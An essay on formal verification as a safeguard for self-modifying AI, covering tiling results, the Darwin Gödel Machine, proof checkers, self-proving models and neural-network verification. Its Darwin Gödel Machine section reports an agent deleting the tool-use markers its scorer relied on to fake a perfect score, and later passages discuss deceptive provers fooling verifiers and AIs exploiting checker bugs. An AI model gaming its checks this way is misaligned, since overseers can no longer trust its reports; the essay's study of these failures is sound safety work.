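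Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and the two are equally good if the environment responds only to behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't work out all its future decisions in advance.

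They also prove a version for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but they have to assume that the agent coordinates with itself. An agent can fail to do this. Suppose it presses a button twice, and gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, and end up with 5 dollars instead of 10. Demski and colleagues call the assumption that this never happens "bold and unjustifiable".

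*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a third theorem from the same paper, which assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It replaces this assumption with a logical inductor and proves, under further conditions, that any advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time. The agent could still occasionally make a bad modification, and a single one may be enough to lose its original goals if it can't be undone. The field is small. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Tiling Agents*, lists five from 2025, two of which announce Demski's lectures.

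### Is survival undecidable?

Gumbau Mezquita, who argues that nobody can fully verify a general AI, represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program into its next version. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. He assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, that a program that never answers counts as unsafe, and that the next version of such a program is also unsafe.

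He concludes that even if people know that the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a version that answers only the input 0. The next version of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can determine whether the current program is safe, but his conclusion assumes that people already know it is. His conclusion does hold for some other ways of producing the next version. For example, if the next version stops answering once the old version would have given a certain answer, no algorithm can always predict whether it will stop.

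Suppose, however, that a system switches to a proposed new version only if a checker verifies a proof that the version is safe, and otherwise keeps the current one. If the checker's axioms are true and the first version is safe, all later versions are safe too, because each step either keeps a safe version or switches to one that has been proven safe. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one.

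The gate accepts only changes that meet the specification, but it also rejects some good ones. The specification must require each new version to keep the gate, unless the system can't alter it.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if the designer allows only a restricted set of changes. A sound checker guarantees that its check is correct for every change it accepts. This contradicts his argument that requiring a proof each time solves only a problem of timing because nothing guarantees that the repeated checks are correct. The purchasing agent could replace its neural network every night and the payment code would still enforce the spending limit, so it is a counterexample to his claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

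### Chains of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita extends his argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. He argues that a supervisor that can judge a general AI must itself be a general AI that modifies itself, so no algorithm can certify that it will stay reliable. A second supervisor that checks the first has the same problem, and any finite chain ends with a supervisor that nobody has certified. A weaker supervisor would see only part of the AI's behaviour, and the AI could break the rules in the part the supervisor doesn't see.

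This is a serious problem for supervisors that rely on their own judgement or on samples of behaviour. A proof checker relies on neither, because it only has to check a proof that the AI has found, and that proof can cover every input. The checker can therefore be much simpler than the AI. It also never modifies itself, so the chain of supervisors can end with it. Gumbau Mezquita is right that something at the top remains uncertified, but it can be an ordinary trusted base instead of another AI.

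A gate like this is useful only if the system can find proofs for the changes that matter. Developers of today's AI agents use tests instead of proofs.

### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the language model it uses. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one. In each round it picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its test results and adds a new feature to its own code, but the language model it uses never changes. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

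The results show that testing can identify useful changes that nobody knows how to prove useful. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20.0 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system did worse when the agent that made the changes stayed fixed, and when each version had to build on the latest one. The improvements carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

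In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix a fault in its language model. The model sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run, as if it had used a tool. To detect this, the scoring program relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it really used a tool. One version of the agent removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. It got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Another version made real progress and scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the functions.

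Requiring a proof of improvement wouldn't have prevented this. A Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have proved that removing the markers was an improvement. But a fixed rule against changing the markers would have prevented it, because a program can check whether the code that records them is still there.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They warn that if the tests leave out a property such as safety, the system could become more misaligned with each generation.

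Later work gives another reason not to rely on a good test score. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between how well a coding agent scores and how much it can improve itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system guides its search with a measure based on whole family lines of agents. If an agent's coding score doesn't reliably predict how well its descendants will code, its score on a safety test may not reliably predict how safe they will be.

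Other systems can change even more of themselves. Live-SWE-Agent, which the same survey describes, revises its own tools while it works on a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that selects agents and maintains the archive is fixed, so an owner could put a gate there. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. An owner of such a system would have to put the gate somewhere the system cannot edit.

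## Can people rely on a proof written by an AI they do not trust?

If an owner lets an AI system change itself only when it supplies a proof, they have to accept proofs from a system they are unsure about. They can do so because the validity of a formal proof depends only on what is written in it. The owner still has to trust the proof checker, the statement the AI proved, and the model of the computer or the world that the statement is about. An AI trained to get its proofs accepted may find weak points in any of these.

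### Finding a proof and checking one

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He later said finding them had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check the multiplication in a few minutes, and it makes no difference whether the factors came from Cole, a computer or a lucky guess.

Each line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A proof checker compares every line with the axioms and rules, and rejects the proof if any line doesn't fit. The check requires no information about why the proof works or how anyone found it. The *kernel*, the part of a proof assistant that does this checking, can therefore be small. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is about 400 lines of code.

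In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) concludes that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. A model may make things up, but the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one.

AI-written proofs can be far too long for people to read. Anthropic reports that its language model Claude took 11 days to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined it and said that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

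Mechanical checking can take a lot of computing power, though. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Using a borrowed machine is fine for a mathematical theorem that other people can recheck, but an owner who seriously distrusts the author of a proof should run the check on a machine that the author doesn't control.

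### Code that carries its own proof

In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee described a way to run programs from strangers safely, which they called *proof-carrying code*. Suppose a computer's owner will run a stranger's program only if it never writes outside memory cells 0 to 99. The program reads a whole number i from a message and, if 0 ≤ i < 50, writes to cell 2i + 1. The procedure is then as follows:

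1. The owner publishes the rule about memory cells.
2. The stranger works out what has to be true for the program to obey it. Here, every i with 0 ≤ i < 50 must satisfy 0 ≤ 2i + 1 ≤ 99.
3. The stranger proves this condition and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The owner's computer reads the program, works out the condition for itself, and checks that the proof establishes that condition.
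5. If the proof passes, the computer runs the program without monitoring its memory use any further.

The stranger can't substitute an easier condition, because the owner's computer derives the condition from the code it has received. If somebody changes i < 50 to i ≤ 50 in transit, the condition becomes false, because i = 50 gives cell 101. No valid proof of it then exists, so the computer rejects the program. If a changed program still passes, it also obeys the rule. For a program with loops, the stranger has to supply an invariant for each loop, and the owner's computer checks each one.

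Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that an operating system uses to sort network traffic. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than ones checked while running. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs, but AI can now do much of that work.

Like a stranger, an AI system can supply code with a proof that the owner can check. If the purchasing agent proposes replacing its own payment code, it can send the new code with a proof that total spending never exceeds 100 pounds. The owner doesn't have to find out why the agent proposed the change.

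### How a correctness proof rules out sabotage

Security engineers often work from lists of known attacks, but attackers keep inventing new ones. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, argues that engineers don't need such a list if they prove *functional correctness*, which means roughly that the program does what its creator intended on every input.

One of his examples is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Suppose someone has proved that it only outputs positive numbers. If a hidden flaw let attackers run their own code inside the service, they could make it output zero. The proof rules out a zero output for every input, so the flaw can't exist. The specification doesn't mention attacks, yet the proof would have failed if the service had such a flaw, even one of a kind nobody had heard of. The same reasoning works for any specification that forbids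 at least one thing the attackers could do with their code.

Sabotage by the program's own author is harder to rule out, because the author doesn't need to take complete control. An AI could write an adding service that gives one particular customer a wrong but positive total. The service would still satisfy a weak specification that only requires totals to be positive. To rule out this sabotage, the owner would need to have specified that the service always returns the correct sum.

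The service could still leak information while returning every sum correctly. For example, it could take slightly longer whenever the next digit of a secret password is odd, which would reveal the pattern to anyone who timed its responses. Chlipala mentions timing leaks as something people have left out of specifications before. His argument protects the owner only if the specification covers everything that matters.

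He also expects people to give a superintelligent AI so much freedom that no short specification could describe what it should do. His argument does apply to systems that contain a trained neural network, as long as the specification can treat the network as an implementation detail. The purchasing agent's spending limit meets this condition, but a requirement to choose good supplies does not, because the quality of the choices depends on the network.

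### Turning crash tests into theorems

Most existing software has no full specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers derived a more limited one from tests that programmers had already written. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification start-up, and used tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source software. These are *fuzz tests*, which feed large amounts of semi-random data into an entry point of a library and report any input that causes a crash.

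A fuzz test already says exactly what should never happen, so the researchers could turn it into a theorem by replacing "no input we tried" with "no input". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they did this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Each theorem has this form:

> For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

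An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code because they believe it will always hold at that point.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the study, reports that they total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work took a few weeks. People took years to write the first seL4 proof, which was far shorter but established much more than the absence of crashes.

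The theorems are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains that a proof about source code needs a mathematical model of the programming language, and applies to the running program only if the compiler translated the program correctly. A proof about the compiled program avoids both requirements, and one model of the processor is enough for programs written in many languages. But the proof still depends on correct models of the processor and of how Linux treats a running program.

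#### What failed proofs found

Trying to prove that a program never crashes can reveal a bug. Suppose a program reads a number n between 0 and 255 from a file and then writes n + 1 bytes into a space that holds 255. To prove that this is safe, Claude would have to show that n + 1 ≤ 255 for every possible n. This is false only when n = 255, so random tests could miss the bug if few of them reach that line of code. Claude can't complete the proof, however, and the condition it can't prove shows where the bug is and which input triggers it.

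OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including some that had gone unnoticed for years, and wrote fixes for them. The bugs included logic errors and security holes. One security hole was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

A failed proof doesn't always mean there is a bug, since the prover may not have found the right invariant. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications of programs that Claude couldn't verify. A proof about a program that Claude repaired doesn't protect people who are still running the old version.

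#### What the theorems leave out

These theorems describe ordinary libraries, not Claude, and they would be just as true if a person had written the proofs. They don't rule out Claude behaving badly in another task.

No-crash theorems also show little about whether the libraries do their jobs. A program that ignores its input and exits at once never crashes. Deleting a feature to fix a bug in it makes the theorem easier to prove, so anyone who accepts such a fix from an AI still has to check that the library works. But Chlipala argues that the theorem does rule out a very serious kind of attack, in which attackers use one of these inputs to run their own code in the program. Attackers who could do that could also make the program crash, and the theorem shows that they can't.

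The proofs model each program as running on its own with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover multiple threads, libraries loaded from separate files at startup, or hardware faults. They also cover only the chosen entry points, so the rest of a library may still have bugs.

Other parts of the study used stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. No proof can confirm that the description matches the real Python, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

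Google DeepMind has applied a similar method to security. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the code that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages. One of the proven properties is *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and Lean's kernel checked them. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, roughly three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code. An AI agent helped write the specifications, with human guidance, and Lean's kernel can't catch mistakes in them.

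Bugs in verified software often turn up outside the part that the proofs cover. This happened with the Lean version of zlib, which kirancodes.me attributes to ten AI agents. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of a later test in which Claude helped run the program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover, including one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

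### What a passed check shows

Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out questions to ask before believing an AI-written Lean proof, starting with whether the formal statement matches what its author claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't even include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

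Reading the statement can be a large job. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-written library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that the system managed to prove the theorem.

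This is good evidence against honest mistakes, because a wrong definition would probably make such an intricate theorem false and therefore unprovable. It is weaker evidence if the AI controls the definitions, because the AI could keep adjusting them until the theorem becomes provable. An owner should therefore finalize the statement and its definitions before the AI starts on the proof. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, can then check that the finished proof establishes the separately supplied statement and uses only permitted axioms.

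People also have to run the check safely. A Lean file can contain code that runs during compilation, and Buzzard put Anthropic's proof in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. A safer method is to export the finished proof as plain data and give it to a separate checker that never runs the author's code.

#### When the checker is wrong

A checker has a *soundness bug* if it accepts a proof that breaks the rules of its logic. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a post-mortem of one in Lean's kernel. A bug that allowed a proof of 0 = 1 would let an AI prove that any program is safe.

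Mathematicians who use a proof assistant rarely come across soundness bugs, because they are trying to write valid proofs. An AI that gets a reward whenever the kernel accepts its proof has a reason to exploit such bugs. The events of 2026 suggest that Kleppmann is too confident in calling it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. But Buzzard disagrees that a Lean check is worth little just because the kernel may have more bugs. Developers can fix a bug and recheck every old proof with the repaired kernel, and any proof that passes again didn't depend on that bug. Repeating a human expert's judgement would take more work.

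A second checker helps most if different people write it from scratch. An invalid proof then has to get past both checkers, and the developers of Lean (2026) point out that any disagreement between independent kernels exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone.

Suppose each of two checkers has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a particular invalid proof. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that both accept it would be 1 in 10,000. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, which students had written independently, on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent mistakes would explain. If half of one checker's mistakes also occur in the other, the chance that both accept the proof rises to 1 in 200. Adding a second checker still reduces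 the risk for little effort, but it can't help if the statement being proved is not the one people intended.

Keles thinks people are more easily misled by proofs than by tests. Anyone can try what a bug report describes, but a claim that software is "formally verified" depends on definitions and models that few people will read. When a handful of researchers spent years on each proof, their reputations and peer review gave some assurance that they had proved something worthwhile. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of formally verified software perhaps a thousandfold, which is too much for reputation and peer review to handle. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and list what the proof assumes.

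### Proving one answer at a time

An AI can also prove claims about its answers, even if nobody can prove anything about the AI itself. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff extended the idea of a proof from a written text to a conversation. In an *interactive proof*, a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's questions, some of which the verifier chooses at random.

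Suppose a colour-blind owner has two balls that look identical to them, and an AI with a camera claims that one is red and the other green. The owner hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The AI can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right each round. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the owner can therefore be almost certain that the balls differ, without trusting the AI or seeing the colours.

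In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such conversations let a verifier with little time confirm any answer that a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take far longer than the verifier has. "Little" and "reasonable" here mean that the time and memory grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

In 2024 Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum applied this to trained models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier, V, that the answer is correct. V has to be sound in the following sense:

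> For every question, every wrong answer and every possible prover, V accepts the answer with probability at most s,

where s is a small number. This is a theorem about V, and it doesn't depend on how anyone trained the model or on what the model is trying to do. The model's own performance is only an average. For questions drawn from some distribution, such as the one it was trained on, it gives a correct answer and convinces V with a certain probability. If it does badly on unusual questions, V will reject more of its answers, but V won't start accepting wrong ones.

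Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Take 84 and 30, whose greatest common divisor is 6. The model outputs 6 along with two more numbers, −1 and 3, and V checks that

- 6 divides both 84 and 30, and
- (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6.

The first check shows that 6 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, and so divides 6. An answer of 3 would pass the first check, but no whole numbers would satisfy the second, since the left-hand side is always a multiple of 6. One message is enough here, and V never makes a mistake, so s is zero.

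The model learned to find the right divisor for almost every pair of numbers, but proving its answers correct was harder. When Amit and colleagues trained it to imitate successful proofs, V accepted its proofs about 60 per cent of the time. Further training that rewarded it when V accepted a proof raised this to about 78 per cent. When its training included the intermediate steps of the calculation, the rate was well above 90 per cent. V rejected many correct answers, as a sound but incomplete verifier may.

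The soundness guarantee depends on V being a fixed algorithm that someone has proved sound. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI tried a looser version on school mathematics problems, using a trained model as the verifier. They trained one prover to be helpful and another to write wrong solutions that looked convincing. The verifier got better at telling their solutions apart, but people with limited time became worse at spotting the errors in the deceptive prover's solutions. A trained verifier may be useful where nobody can write down what a correct answer is, but researchers have to measure its reliability, and a more capable prover may produce errors that it misses.

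Even a perfect verifier reveals very little about a model's aims. Suppose an owner asks for a basket of office supplies that contains ten packs of paper and costs at most 100 pounds. V can check both conditions, but many baskets satisfy them. A model that secretly favours one supplier can always choose the one that earns that supplier the most money, and V will accept it. A model asked for a greatest common divisor has no such choice, because each pair of numbers has only one. But a model with bad aims can still give the correct divisor whenever it expects a check, or decline to answer when V would reject a wrong answer. Its accepted answers would be just as reliable as those of a model with good aims.

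## What can be proved about a neural network?

Engineers can prove some properties of a network itself, whereas a proof attached to one answer, such as a greatest common divisor, covers only that answer. Most often they prove that the network gives the same answer for every input in a small region, such as every slightly altered copy of one photograph. None of these proofs is about the network's goals. Tools can now produce them for some image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, but for language models they cover only small models or single parts of a model.

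### Why verifying the code is not enough

A neural network is a long calculation that uses numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set by training. The program that runs it can be a few hundred lines long and could be verified as the seL4 team verified their kernel. But the same program can run a network that recognises road signs or one with random weights, so a proof that covers both can establish little more than that the program never crashes and always returns a list of scores. The network's response to an image of a stop sign depends on the weights, which nobody chose one by one for a reason.

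Most networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The property that researchers most often try to prove is *local robustness*. For an image x that belongs to class c, it says:

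> For every image x′ in which no colour value differs from x by more than ε, the network gives class c a higher score than any other class.

Researchers care about this because attackers can often make a network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that people don't notice. Testing can't rule such changes out because there are too many to try. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value can change by up to 2, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ altered pictures.

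### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and the output

> y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The claim to prove is that y is never more than 1.5.

*Interval arithmetic* tracks a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds on y are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats the two differences as unrelated. One is always the negative of the other, so they can't both be 1.

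Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

The cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim is true.

Modern tools often avoid the split by using straight lines instead of intervals. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

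> y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, represent how each unit depends on the inputs. *Bound propagation* computes bounds of this kind layer by layer through the network.

A verifier also needs lines below ReLU, and it can use αz for any α between 0 and 1, since αz is never above ReLU(z). For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is never more than 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the upper bound is x, and with α = 1 it is 1 − x, both of which can be as high as 1. With α = 0.5 the bound is exactly 0.5. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for good values of α with the same kind of gradient method that developers use to train networks.

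In a deep network the errors from these lines build up, so verifiers combine them with case splits. This is *branch-and-bound*:

1. Calculate a bound for the whole region. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If there is one, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the matter, pick a ReLU whose input might be positive or negative, split the region into those two cases, and repeat the procedure for each.

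Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units can produce more than a billion. Usually there are far fewer, because the method can settle many cases before splitting every undecided unit, and a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region needs no split. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, the method would answer every question of this kind about a ReLU network.

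### The worst case

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Agarwal relies on this result for networks of fixed size.

The reason is that a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is satisfied. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the choice breaks this clause and 0 otherwise. A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so each variable x gets the extra term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of these terms, which is never negative and reaches zero for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always determine whether the output stays above zero could therefore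 solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

No method can do that quickly in every case unless P = NP, which is still an open question. But NP-hardness doesn't determine how slow the methods must be. To estimate the time needed, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. In 2025, for example, Vincent Froese and colleagues showed that if the hypothesis is true, simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method for several questions about small ReLU networks.

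In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, and an Anthropic model separately found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Estimates that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, though some may still be true. The NP-hardness result did not depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithm does not immediately provide a practical verifier, because 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ can still grow faster than any polynomial and translating a large network into a 3-SAT puzzle can require an enormous number of variables.

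Agarwal also points out that a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive units, and that the number of regions can grow extremely fast with depth. A verifier doesn't have to check the regions one by one, so this growth is less of a problem than it seems. In the two-input example, a single linear bound covered both regions.

### Results from the verification competitions

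Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year, with 16 sets of problems in the main track and 9 in a second one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 sets in the main track.

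The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
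| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road signs, with two-valued weights | about 1–2 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. The tool solved every problem about the largest network, VGG16, but left more than a third of the problems about the small transformers unsolved. If a region is small enough, most units keep the same sign even in a huge network, so there are few to split. In some of the VGG16 problems, only one pixel changes. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, but its properties cover much larger regions, and just two tools solved them all.

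Verification has become much faster. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. One of them was Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months by having Claude write the code. It came second overall, solving 3,108 problems.

The 94 per cent comes from a selected group of problems, so it doesn't estimate what share of an arbitrary network's properties could be proved. The entrants vote on which sets of problems go into the main track, and the people who propose the sets often filter the problems. For the vision transformers, they removed the images that a simple method could already verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample.

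A tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties, while the competition's winner proved 123. The competition treats "proved" as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the proposers had already removed the images where counterexamples were easy to find. The scores therefore can't show whether ACT was much better at these problems or had a bug. ACT did give ten wrong answers on other problems.

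Even the winner gave one wrong answer in 2026. Some tools are also sound only in theory, because their mathematics requires exact numbers, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues describe counterexamples so close to the boundary that whether they count depends on the order in which a computer adds the numbers.

The tools don't have to supply a proof that a separate checker could confirm, so anyone relying on a result has to trust the whole verifier. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Until then, a proof that Claude writes in Lean is easier to trust than a verdict of "proved" from a verifier that Claude wrote.

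### Training a network to be provable

Developers can make verification easier by training for it. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on its training images. *Certified training* also reduces an upper bound on the errors that small changes to those images could cause. Ladner and colleagues give results for some of the best networks of this kind, on two standard collections of small photographs:

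| Photographs and largest change to each colour value | Right on the original | Proved right for every allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step out of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 right, so networks with this guarantee are much less accurate. A larger network doesn't always help. A wider version of the first one got 85.4 per cent of the original photographs right, but α,β-CROWN could prove it robust on only 60.3 per cent. The verifier timed out on 14.3 per cent, against 6.6 per cent for the narrower network. The extra timeouts are enough to explain the whole drop in the share proved, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

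#### Adding noise and taking a vote

*Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, works for a network of any design. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. A slightly different picture produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p above one half, the answer stays the same for every change of length less than

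> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random number stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to find a lower limit for p with 99.9 per cent confidence. The formula is proven, but each certificate has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

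On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified the correct answer for 49 per cent of test pictures against any change of length up to 0.5. That is a small change. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture, it moves each by about a third of one brightness step. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so the original network, run once without noise, may be as fragile as before.

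### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks because their attention layers, which set how much each word influences the others, multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives tighter bounds for these products. If q and k are both between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and also at most k. An earlier method always used the same one of these bounds, while Liu and colleagues use the mixture (1 − α)q + αk and search for the best α.

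This method was tested on transformers with up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. For the deepest ones, it could verify a region up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. On one set of reviews, it took about 16 minutes per problem, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method.

A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and the region a proof covers consists of small changes to the numbers for one word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the usual regions in its experiments extended only 3 to 7 per cent of the way to the nearest other word, so a proof for a region that small doesn't cover replacing even one word with a synonym.

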